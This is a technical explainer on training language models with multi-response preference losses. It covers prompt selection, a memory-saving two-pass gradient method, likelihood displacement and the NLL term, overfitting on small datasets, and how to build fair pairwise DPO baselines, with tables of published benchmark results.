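Some prompts are more useful for training than others. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each would beat each of the others, and calculate the variance of these probabilities. Four responses with rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 1 have a preference variance of 0.149, compared with 0.002 for rewards of 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9. They prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt, averaged over pairs of the model's own responses, cannot exceed a constant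 times the cube root of this variance. That limit is only about four times as high in the first example as in the second. Because it is an upper limit, it rules out large updates when the responses have nearly equal rewards but does not guarantee them when the rewards vary.

The experimental result is stronger than the theorem. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset with its original labels. Reward models with one or three billion parameters were good enough to select these prompts. But the method still requires generating and scoring several responses for every candidate prompt.

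Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, avoid much of that work by selecting prompts first, so that they don't have to generate responses to all of them. They also object to choosing pairs by the size of the reward gap alone, because a pair with a wide gap teaches the model little if the model already ranks it correctly. Their method, DOTA, instead estimates the size of the gradient each pair would produce in the current model. In online training, it cut total computation to about a third without lowering performance.

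Both methods discard prompts from a large pool. Keeping a tenth of UltraFeedback leaves about 6,400 prompts, but keeping a tenth of a 2,000-prompt dataset leaves 200. For a small dataset, selection is therefore most useful before labelling, when a developer has many unlabelled prompts but can collect responses for only some of them.

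## Running the training: memory, stability and overfitting

A multi-response loss needs more memory than DPO, and in some settings it can ruin a model that DPO would only have weakened. Small datasets add the risk of overfitting, especially when several comparisons share a response.

### Why the responses share memory

When a language model processes a response, each layer produces intermediate values called activations, which the program needs again to compute the gradient. In ordinary fine-tuning, every response has its own loss, so the program can process one response, add its gradient to a running total and discard the activations before processing the next.

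In the running example, how hard a multi-response loss pushes y₁ up depends on the implicit rewards of the other responses, so the program cannot compute the gradient for y₁ until it has processed them too. The simplest implementation processes all K responses together and keeps their activations until the end. DPO does the same with two responses, so four responses need about twice as much memory for activations, and sixteen about eight times as much.

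Leng and colleagues ran out of memory with the simple method on 80-gigabyte GPUs, using K = 16 and up to 8,192 tokens per response. Many small datasets need far less memory. Four UltraFeedback responses of average length total about 1,200 tokens, while one of Leng and colleagues' groups could have 131,000. With K = 4 and short responses, the simple method may well fit in memory.

### Splitting the loss into pairs

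The all-pairs loss is an average of separate pair losses, so a program can also process one pair at a time and keep only two responses in memory, but it then processes each response again for every pair that includes it. If half of the K responses are preferred, there are K²/4 pairs. At two passes through the model per pair, that makes 8 passes for K = 4 and 128 for K = 16. A full ranking needs 12 and 240.

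Gupta and colleagues object that running DPO on all pairs takes much more computation. This is true if a program processes each pair separately, but it can also compute the same loss from one pass per response. The mean-margin, MPO, softmax and Plackett-Luce losses are not sums over pairs, so a program cannot compute them one pair at a time.

### The two-pass method

GroupDPO, the implementation by Leng and colleagues, works with any of these losses and keeps only one response's activations in memory at a time. It goes through each batch twice:

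1. Run the model on every response without storing activations, and compute each implicit reward $u_i$.
2. For each response, compute the coefficient $c_i=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u_i$, which is how much the loss changes when that implicit reward changes. From here on, treat it as a fixed number.
3. Run the model on each response again, this time with activations. Compute the gradient of $c_i u_i$, add it to the running total and discard the activations.
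4. Update the model, then compute new coefficients for the next batch.

The coefficients are the pushes from the earlier tables with their signs reversed. Take the all-pairs loss with y₁ and y₂ preferred, and write $g_i$ for the gradient of $u_i$ with respect to the model's parameters. Each of the four pairs contributes its DPO weight times a difference of two gradients, so the gradient of the loss is

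$$-\tfrac14\big[0.332(g_1-g_3)+0.250(g_1-g_4)+0.269(g_2-g_3)+0.198(g_2-g_4)\big].$$

Collecting the terms for each response gives

$$-0.145\,g_1-0.117\,g_2+0.150\,g_3+0.112\,g_4.$$

This is exactly the gradient of the weighted sum in step 3, with the four numbers as coefficients. The same holds for any loss that depends on the responses only through their implicit rewards, because of the chain rule.

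The weighted sum has the same gradient as the loss but a different value. In the example, the sum is −0.26 and the loss is 0.31. At the start of training, the sum is zero. To plot the loss, a developer should therefore record its value from the first pass. The developer should also turn off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because otherwise the two passes will use slightly different models.

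| Implementation | Responses in memory at once | Passes per prompt, K = 4 | Passes per prompt, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | K | 4 | 16 |
| Split into pairs | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Two-pass | 1 | 4, plus 4 without gradients | 16, plus 16 without gradients |

A pass with gradients takes about three times as much computation as one without, so the two-pass method needs about a third more than the joint one. Leng and colleagues found that memory use hardly changed with K. They also compared the two methods' gradients on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.96 and mostly above 0.98. They attributed the remaining difference to rounding and the order of the calculations.

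### Training without the NLL term

Many developers add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the preference loss. This term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, which trains the model to keep their probability high. Leng and colleagues normally gave it a weight of 1 but also trained without it. Their multi-response runs used eight preferred and eight dispreferred responses per prompt, while their DPO runs used one random pair. The table gives average benchmark scores at the end of training with β = 2.

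| Loss | Gemma 3 4B, without NLL | Gemma 3 4B, with NLL | Olmo 3 7B, without NLL | Olmo 3 7B, with NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 24.1 | 31.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| All-pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| MPO | 15.6 | 30.3 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Softmax | 16.4 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| Mean-margin | 8.6 | 29.7 | 2.1 | 47.8 |

Before training, Gemma scored 27.9 and Olmo 39.0. Without the NLL term, every multi-response loss made both models worse, and the Olmo model trained with the mean-margin loss scored zero on 13 of 15 benchmarks. DPO also made Gemma worse, but by much less, and it improved Olmo.

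The collapse happened late in the multi-response Olmo runs without the NLL term. Their best checkpoints came after 200 to 300 of the 1,139 training steps and scored between 42 and 46, well above the starting model. At 128 prompts per step, one pass over 2,000 prompts takes only 16 steps, so a small run may end long before any collapse. But with 16 prompts per step and three passes, the same dataset gives 375 steps.

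These results probably overstate how much the preference loss and the NLL term achieve together on Gemma. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave a score of 29.8, about the same as the multi-response losses with the NLL term. On Olmo it gave 42.5, so comparing responses clearly added something for that model. Leng and colleagues removed the NLL term only at β = 2, the lowest value they tried, and a higher β might have prevented some of the damage.

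In their online experiment, where the model wrote new answers to maths problems during training, removing the term lowered scores by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. However, that comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it would not show any later collapse.

### How preferred responses lose probability

The collapse likely happened because the preferred responses became less probable. Without the NLL term, their implicit reward fell sharply under all four multi-response losses, and adding the term largely prevented the drop.

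These losses allow such a fall because they depend only on differences between implicit rewards. If the implicit reward of the preferred response drops to −5 and that of the dispreferred one to −10, the margin is 5 and the DPO loss is below 0.01. With β = 0.1 and a response of 305 tokens, an implicit reward of −5 means that each token of the preferred response has become about 15 per cent less likely on average. The lost probability goes to other text that no judge has seen.

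In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single training prompt. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

They trace the problem to pairs that look similar to the model. If two responses have similar internal representations, pushing one down also pulls the other down. Their measure of similarity, the CHES score, is

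$$\langle h_+,h_-\rangle-\lVert h_+\rVert^2,$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording differs, did not predict the losses.

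Near-duplicate responses may matter more as K, the number of responses per prompt, grows. Four samples from one model are likely to include near-duplicates, and a multi-response loss can treat one as preferred and the other as rejected. This is less likely when training uses only the best and worst responses. Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs, so the effect of K is still a guess.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, the "squeezing effect". Suppose the next word could be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and training pushes C down. One gradient step of size 1 on the words' scores changes the probabilities to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. B loses probability even though training did not target it, because the step raises the score of A, already the most likely word, by more than it raises B's. If B belongs to the preferred response,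 this lowers that response's probability. The effect gets stronger as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, so it builds up over a long training run.

There is no agreed explanation for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists limited model capacity and the fine-tuning that precedes DPO among the proposed causes. It notes that displacement is especially harmful in maths, where few responses are correct.

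### What the NLL term can and cannot fix

Razin and colleagues compared the NLL term with removing similar pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70 per cent of pairs, both were refusals. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Adding the NLL term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well.

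Filtering this severe would leave 100 to 300 of 2,000 prompts. With several responses per prompt, a developer may be able to keep the prompt and drop only the response or comparison that fails the filter.

A model can get worse at tasks outside its training data even when training keeps up the probability of preferred responses. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a model trained with DPO and an NLL term got worse at some of these tasks, although the implicit reward of its preferred responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05. The implicit reward of its dispreferred responses fell to −14.2.

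The term also trains the model to imitate every response in the preferred group, including any the judge put there by mistake. This removes much of MPO's tolerance for such judging errors. With a full ranking, it is safer to apply the term only to the top response, or to the top two if both are good but the judge is unreliable at picking the better one.

### Repeated passes over a small dataset

A dataset of 500 prompts gives only four steps per pass at 128 prompts per step, so people may want to make many passes over it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how repeated passes can affect a model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with β = 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

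| Passes over the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After two passes, DPO had made the model worse than before training. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. More training is unlikely to reverse a fall in the first pass, so such a fall is a good reason to stop.

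Pipano and colleagues' own loss, SquaredPO, multiplies β for each response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model grows as a response loses probability. It avoided the decline but barely improved on the starting model.

They also offer a theoretical reason for the problem. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only those in the dataset. In the second case, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best model gives each response in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its original probability. Nearly all possible responses are still outside the dataset with four responses per prompt instead of two, so adding responses is unlikely to help.

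Using fewer prompts per step is a safer way to get more updates from a small dataset. With 16 prompts per step, one pass over 500 prompts gives about 31 updates, and the model trains on each response only once.

### Comparisons that share a response

If the comparisons from a ranking of K responses are shuffled into the dataset as separate pairs, a single pass uses each response K−1 times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites this repetition as the reason InstructGPT's reward model overfitted so quickly.

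The InstructGPT developers stopped the overfitting by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. The model processes each response once, and the average loss over the comparisons contributes to one update. This change improved accuracy on held-out data and saved computation. Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as one with four.

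*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses, five per scientist. When the training data included comparisons that followed from others, such as A over C when the data already had A over B and B over C, accuracy reached nearly 90 per cent in training but stayed below 60 per cent on test data. The researchers therefore left those comparisons out.

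When responses are ranked, grouping is the better remedy to try first. Dropping every comparison that follows from others would leave only pairs of neighbouring responses, which a judge is most likely to put in the wrong order, and would discard the comparison between the best and worst responses.

When a prompt has too many responses to fit in one batch, *Cheems* (2025), a paper on a reward model for Chinese, moves the rest to the next batch. Splitting eight ranked responses into two groups of four loses 16 of the 28 comparisons, but the model still processes each response only once per pass.

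These three examples involve reward models, but the reasoning also applies to DPO, because its loss has the same form and splitting a ranking into pairs repeats the responses in the same way.

### Settings that depend on K

A β that works well for pairs may not suit larger groups. On Olmo 3 7B with K = 16, Leng and colleagues found that raising β from 2 to 15 lowered the final score from 52.0 to 44.8 for the all-pairs loss but raised it from 47.8 to 50.7 for the mean-margin loss. On Gemma 3 4B, the higher value raised scores for all four multi-response losses by one or two points. β therefore needs tuning for each loss, model and K. Multi-DPO's weighted sum grows with K, so a sensible starting value is the β used for pairs divided by K/2.

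**Length normalisation.** Leng and colleagues divide each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Without this step, long responses tend to have implicit rewards that are larger in magnitude because they contain more tokens. The gap between the longest and shortest responses also grows with the number of responses per prompt. If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the average gap is 169 tokens for two responses, 309 for four and 427 for eight.

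Length normalisation changes the scale of β. For responses of 305 tokens, β = 2 with normalisation is equivalent to about 0.007 without it, and Zephyr's β of 0.1 without normalisation is equivalent to about 30 with it. Copying a value from one setup to the other can make the penalty hundreds of times too strong or too weak.

**Learning rate.** When training on several responses per prompt, it is safer to start with the learning rate that works for pairs, or a slightly lower one, than with a higher one. The all-pairs gradient is the average of the gradients from all possible random pairs, so Leng and colleagues show that it has no more variance than the gradient from one random pair, and usually less. These steadier gradients also move the model further in a consistent direction, and at the same β, all four multi-response losses produced wider margins than DPO.

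**Weight of the NLL term.** Summing the pair losses instead of averaging them weakens the NLL term relative to the preference loss as K grows. At the start of training, the six summed comparisons in a ranking of four push the top response up with a strength of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a single pair, while the push from the NLL term stays the same. Adam does not correct this because it rescales the combined gradient. Raising β also makes the NLL term relatively weaker. With length normalisation, the two losses push a preferred response equally hard at the start when β = 2, but the preference loss pushes 7.5 times as hard when β = 15.

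### Warning signs

The training loss reveals few of these problems. A developer should also track the average implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses separately, and how often the model orders held-out pairs correctly. The held-out pairs must come from prompts that are not in the training data, since two comparisons from one prompt can share a response. With 200 held-out prompts, one pair each and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Using all six pairs from each prompt reduces this error, but by less than six independent pairs would.

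A model can rank held-out pairs accurately and still write poor answers, because both responses in a pair can lose probability while their order stays correct. It is therefore worth generating new answers every few checkpoints and having a judge compare them with the starting model's.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Memory runs out when K increases | The program keeps activations for all K responses | The two-pass method, or smaller groups that do not repeat a response |
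| The plotted loss starts at zero or is negative | The plot shows the two-pass method's weighted sum | Record the original loss from the first pass |
| The loss falls, but so does the implicit reward of preferred responses | Likelihood displacement | Add or strengthen the NLL term, remove very similar pairs, stop earlier |
| Accuracy rises on training pairs but not on held-out ones | Too many passes, or shuffled comparisons that share responses | One pass, with all of a prompt's comparisons in one batch element |
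| Held-out accuracy is good, but new answers are worse | Probability has moved to text outside the dataset | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then train with an NLL term or a higher β |
| Preferred responses hold steady, but other tasks get worse | Training has pushed dispreferred responses down very far | Stop earlier, and test tasks outside the training data |
| Training becomes unstable only at a larger K | The loss sums over pairs, or β and the learning rate suit only K = 2 | Average over pairs, then tune β and the learning rate again |
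| Answers keep getting longer | Preferred responses are longer, or long responses dominate the loss | Compare lengths within each prompt, and normalise by length |

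## Comparing with a fair pairwise baseline

Multi-response training that runs without trouble must still outperform DPO on two responses, and its advantage depends heavily on which two responses DPO uses. In Leng and colleagues' comparison, choosing a better pair removes about two thirds of the average gain from using more responses on one model and more than nine tenths on another.

### What has to be equal

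Both runs should train on the same prompts after filtering. With right-or-wrong labels, a larger K leaves more prompts usable, so runs that start with the same prompts can end up training on different numbers of them.

The pairwise baseline's two responses should come from the same set that the multi-response loss uses, with labels from the same judge. Otherwise the gain may come from better responses or better labels.

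Each loss should also be tuned over the same number of settings of β, the learning rate and the stopping point. Suppose repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of four equally good settings will then score, on average, about 0.5 points above their true level. The best of sixteen, such as four multi-response losses with four values of β each, will score about 0.9 points above it.

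Computation is harder to equalise. With K = 16, each training step processes eight times as many responses as with K = 2. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps shows whether the extra responses contain useful information. Whether they justify the extra computation depends on how the methods compare after the same training time. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO by training time on Mistral 7B, and MPO was ahead at every time they checked.

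### Random pair, best-worst pair and all pairs

Suppose each prompt has 16 scored responses, with the top eight as the preferred group. A random pair takes one response from each half. The all-pairs gradient is the average over all such pairs, so at the start of training, DPO on random pairs has the same expected gradient as the all-pairs loss, but it uses two responses per prompt instead of 16. Random pairs are therefore a good baseline for testing whether more responses help when their average quality stays the same.

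Using the best-worst pair also raises the quality of the preferred response. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while a random one from the top eight is on average only 0.8 above it. A developer who has the scores can pick the best response without extra work. The practical question is therefore whether training on the other 14 responses adds anything to training on the best and the worst.

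A third baseline applies the DPO loss to every pair as a separate training example. A method that beats it must have a better loss or a better way of grouping comparisons, because both train on all the responses.

| Pairwise baseline | What DPO trains on | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | Two responses of typical quality for their groups | More responses of the same average quality help |
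| Best-worst pair | The two extremes | The responses in between add something |
| All pairs separately | Every response, several times | The loss or the grouping of comparisons helps |

Using every pair can weaken the baseline. Gupta and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with four responses per prompt and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. DPO scored 16.6 per cent with one pair per prompt and 14.9 with all six for Mistral 7B, and 16.9 and 16.3 respectively for Llama 3 8B. The drop was larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical queries, where the score fell from 12.7 to 8.8 for Mistral and from 18.5 to 13.7 for Llama. Six pairs per prompt mean six times as many updates at the same batch size, so a learning rate that suits one pair may be too high.

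Liu, Qin and colleagues found the opposite with eight responses per prompt. DPO did better with all the pairs than with one sampled pair at a time, so they trained all their pairwise baselines on every pair.

### Sixteen responses against two

Leng and colleagues took prompts from the preference dataset for Olmo 3 and collected responses from a pool of 16 models. They scored the responses with a reward model and dropped prompts where the two groups' scores overlapped. Training took one pass over about 146,000 prompts. The two smaller models used K = 16, and the 32-billion-parameter model used K = 8. The scores below are averages over 15 benchmarks (13 for Gemma) of maths, reasoning, programming and instruction-following. All these runs included the NLL term.

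| | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best-worst pair | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| Average multi-response gain over random pair | −0.6 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Average multi-response gain over best-worst pair | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |

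On Gemma, no multi-response loss outperformed single-pair DPO, although Leng and colleagues conclude that such losses consistently do. The softmax loss tied with DPO on a random pair, but only at a checkpoint after 200 steps. By the end of training it had fallen to 28.2, while DPO reached its score of 32.8 at the final step.

They also write that the best-worst pair narrows the gap without changing the conclusion. That is true of the 7B model, where all four losses stayed ahead by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On the 32B model, the mean-margin loss fell behind the best-worst pair and the softmax loss only matched it. The all-pairs loss has the best results on both Olmo models, but its lead shrinks against the best-worst pair, from 3.5 to 1.5 points on the 7B model and from 3.1 to 1.2 on the 32B model.

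The best-worst pair also had less tuning. For the two smaller models, Leng and colleagues tried four values of β with the random pair and with each multi-response loss, but they report the best-worst pair only at β = 2. Because best-worst pairs act like a lower β, a higher β might have worked better for them. If every method uses β = 2, the average lead over the best-worst pair on the 7B model falls from 1.0 to 0.5 points, and on Gemma, three of the four multi-response losses score below both pairwise baselines.

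On the 32B model, which used β = 2 throughout, the best-worst pair and the multi-response losses improved on the random pair almost entirely in maths. The random pair averaged 52.8 on the maths benchmarks, the best-worst pair 59.4 and the multi-response losses between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other tasks, the random pair scored 59.0 and the best-worst pair 57.7, and only the all-pairs loss beat the random pair, at 59.5. A likely reason is that the top-scored solution to a maths problem is correct more often than a random one from the top half, an advantage that matters less on tasks with many acceptable answers.

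Leng and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so differences of under a point are weak evidence. A single benchmark can produce a difference that small. On a set of logic puzzles, the 32B model scored 12.1 with the mean-margin loss and 19.4 with the best-worst pair, and this gap accounts for half a point of the difference between the two methods' overall averages.

### Tasks with only right and wrong answers

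If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, the labels give no way to pick a best or worst response, so a random right answer paired with a random wrong one is already a fair baseline.

Leng and colleagues' online experiment makes this kind of comparison. Qwen3 4B generated eight answers to each maths problem during training, and every method used β = 5. On six maths benchmarks, DPO averaged 45.7, all-pairs 46.6, softmax 47.3, and both mean-margin and MPO 47.6. These gains of 0.9 to 1.9 points over DPO are better evidence that the extra responses help than the larger gains over the random pair in the offline experiment. However, each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, which inflates the results for all the methods.

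Liu, Sun and colleagues report larger gains, also with eight new responses per prompt. They trained 4B Qwen3 models on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and programming tasks (APPS). Their DPO baseline used the highest- and lowest-scored of the same eight responses. The table shows accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over several seeds, and includes SWEPO, an earlier weighted group loss by Gupta and colleagues.

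| Loss | GSM8K | MATH | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-worst pair | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRO | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| MPO | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.9 | 67.4 ± 1.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

On GSM8K, every multi-response loss beat DPO. On APPS, where answers can pass some tests and fail others, only GraphDPO beat DPO by more than the variation between seeds. Using all eight responses was therefore not enough on its own to produce a clear gain there.

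Part of GraphDPO's lead does not come from the number of responses. With K = 2, GraphDPO, PRO and DPO have the same ranking loss. Yet GraphDPO with K = 2 scored 88.8 on GSM8K, while PRO with K = 2 scored 86.7 and DPO with a pair chosen from eight responses scored 87.1.

Ties are the most likely explanation. The untrained model already solved 81 per cent of the test problems, and if all problems were equally hard, two of its answers would both be right or both be wrong 69 per cent of the time. GraphDPO skips these tied pairs, while a strict ranking loss puts them in an arbitrary order and trains on it. A DPO baseline that did not skip ties would have the same problem. β may also matter. Liu, Sun and colleagues set it to 0.05 for GSM8K, 0.002 for MATH and 0.5 for APPS, and values that suit GraphDPO with eight responses may not suit DPO with two.

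They also attribute GraphDPO's gains to its ability to use several levels of quality. On APPS, GraphDPO improved the pass rate over the untrained model by 16.8 points on prompts where that model's answers fell into two levels, 25.9 points on those with three, and 36.2 points on those with four or more. These figures don't compare GraphDPO with DPO, and any method has room to improve on prompts with many levels, because the model already partly solves them. Only 13 prompts had four or more levels. The two-level group must also include prompts on which all the answers tied, since it contains 329 of the 400 prompts although only 47 per cent had two levels or more.

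### Increasing K with the same prompts

Leng and colleagues also varied K on Olmo 3 7B. They use "group size" sometimes for the total number of responses and sometimes for the number on each side, so their main experiment, with K = 16, has a group size of 16 in the text and 8 in the detailed results. The table converts all group sizes to K. With K = 2, all four losses are the same as DPO on a random pair.

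| K | All-pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 | MPO, β = 5 | Mean-margin, β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| 16 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement had come by K = 8, and the softmax loss performed worse beyond that. The best-worst pair, at 50.5, did about as well as the all-pairs loss with four responses while training on half as much text. Like the groups, it needed scores for the whole pool.

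The mean-margin column exaggerates how much K affects the score. Leng and colleagues used β = 15, the best value for 16 responses, at every K, and it works badly with two. With K = 4, the mean-margin loss scored 3.1 points below DPO trained on a random pair at β = 2. If β had been tuned separately for each K, the score would have risen less steeply with K.

GraphDPO shows a similar pattern on GSM8K, with scores of 88.8, 92.0, 92.1 and 92.4 for K = 2, 4, 6 and 8. Here a larger K also makes more prompts usable, because more of them have both a right and a wrong answer. If the success rate were 81 per cent on every problem, 31 per cent of prompts would have both at K = 2, 57 per cent at K = 4 and 82 per cent at K = 8. Some of the gain from two to four responses may therefore come from training on nearly twice as many prompts.

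Liu, Qin and colleagues separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of the loss more cleanly. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. The model wrote up to eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair. All-pairs DPO, Plackett-Luce DPO and LiPO-λ did better with lists longer than two, so extra responses helped even when the loss stayed pairwise. Only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew.

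LiPO-λ also beat the DPO variants by what they call a clear margin. Those baselines used the same responses and all the pairs, so the margin measures the value of weighting the pairs, not of collecting more responses. However, they chose each run's checkpoint with the same model that had labelled the training data, which could favour a loss that fits that model's errors.

Gupta and colleagues used MPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, and found that its AlpacaEval 2 scores improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight. The exception is Wu and colleagues' online test, described earlier, in which training on four responses did slightly worse than training on two unless the loss allowed for ranking errors.

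### When the baseline differs in more than K

The largest published gains come from comparisons that change several things at once. Gupta and colleagues found modest gains when they trained on the existing UltraFeedback responses with K = 4.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback responses | 16.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback responses | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
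| Mistral 7B Instruct, own responses | 26.8 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, own responses | 40.3 | 49.0 | 52.1 |

In the first two rows, MPO leads by 1.8 and 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.4 points for single scores in the last two rows, so leads of this size could be due to chance. W-MPO's leads of 3.7 and 3.2 points are more convincing, but on Arena-Hard neither method beat DPO by more than half a point. Gupta and colleagues list both the best-worst pair and the Zephyr rule as baselines but don't specify which one produced the DPO scores.

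MPO's larger lead of 8.7 points in the last row combines the effects of the loss, the number of responses, the labels and the tuning, and there is no way to separate them. Gupta and colleagues trained MPO on the two best and the two worst of five responses per prompt, but did not run DPO on these responses. They copied the DPO scores in the last two rows from the paper on SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model. That paper came out in May 2024, and the one on the reward model that labelled MPO's data came out in October 2024, so the DPO runs almost certainly used different labels.

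Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MPPO*, changed the definition of the reward along with K. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with K = 4 and no reference model. In place of the implicit reward they used p, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to a response's tokens. Their best loss compares the top-scored response with the other three:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(3p_w-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_{l_i}\Big).$$

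On Arena-Hard, MPPO scored 21.6 per cent, against 15.9 for DPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs but, like MPPO, has no reference model, scored 23.4. MPPO's lead over DPO on this benchmark may therefore come from dropping the reference model, although SimPO had much more tuning. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, MPPO was 0.23 points ahead of DPO and 0.19 ahead of SimPO.

Even a single-pair version of this loss would not be a fair baseline. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the margin for one pair cannot exceed 1, and the loss cannot fall below 0.31. With three dispreferred responses, the margins can add up to 3, and the loss can fall to 0.05. Adding responses therefore has the same effect as tripling β, and the single-pair version would need its margin multiplied by 3 to match.

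### Which pair to pick from a larger pool

Sampling more responses per prompt makes the best one better and the worst one worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends using the better preferred responses without also using ever-worse dispreferred ones. In its experiments, results improved with the quality of the preferred response and were best when the dispreferred response scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean. It proposes pairing the best of all the responses with the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random.

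The difference between this rule and the best-worst pair matters mainly for large pools. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of four responses is on average 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, the lowest of 16 is 1.8 below and the lowest of 30 is 2.0 below. The lowest of five is only 1.2 below, so it is a rough substitute for the recommended point. The worst response falls well past that point only when there are hundreds of responses, reaching about 2.7 below for 200. By this standard, the best-worst pair was a sensible choice for Leng and colleagues' pool.

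The preferred response seems to matter more than the dispreferred one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. It also cites earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random other one (the Zephyr rule) gave similar results to pairing it with the worst. If those results hold generally, the Zephyr rule is about as strong a baseline as the best-worst pair, and most of the improvement over a random pair comes from using the best response as the preferred one.

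A very poor dispreferred response may even be a disadvantage. *AIR* (2025) favours moderate score gaps and finds that two good responses make a better pair than two bad ones with the same gap, for example 9 and 7 rather than 3 and 1. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than pairs where it scored 6 or less. *DCRM* (2025) proposes choosing the pair by a measure that combines the reward gap with how much the responses differ in other ways. The aim is a pair that differs mainly in quality, which choosing the largest reward gap does not guarantee.

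*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the question from theory. Suppose the preferred responses come from the reference model, and π* is the model that training should produce. DPO recovers π* if the dispreferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_l$ with

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

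If β = 0.1 and π* makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference model does, then before normalisation that response should be only about 37 per cent rarer among the dispreferred responses than in the reference model's output. The ideal dispreferred response is therefore close to an ordinary sample rather than the worst of many. This result assumes that the preferred responses are also ordinary samples, which is not true when a developer picks the best of several.

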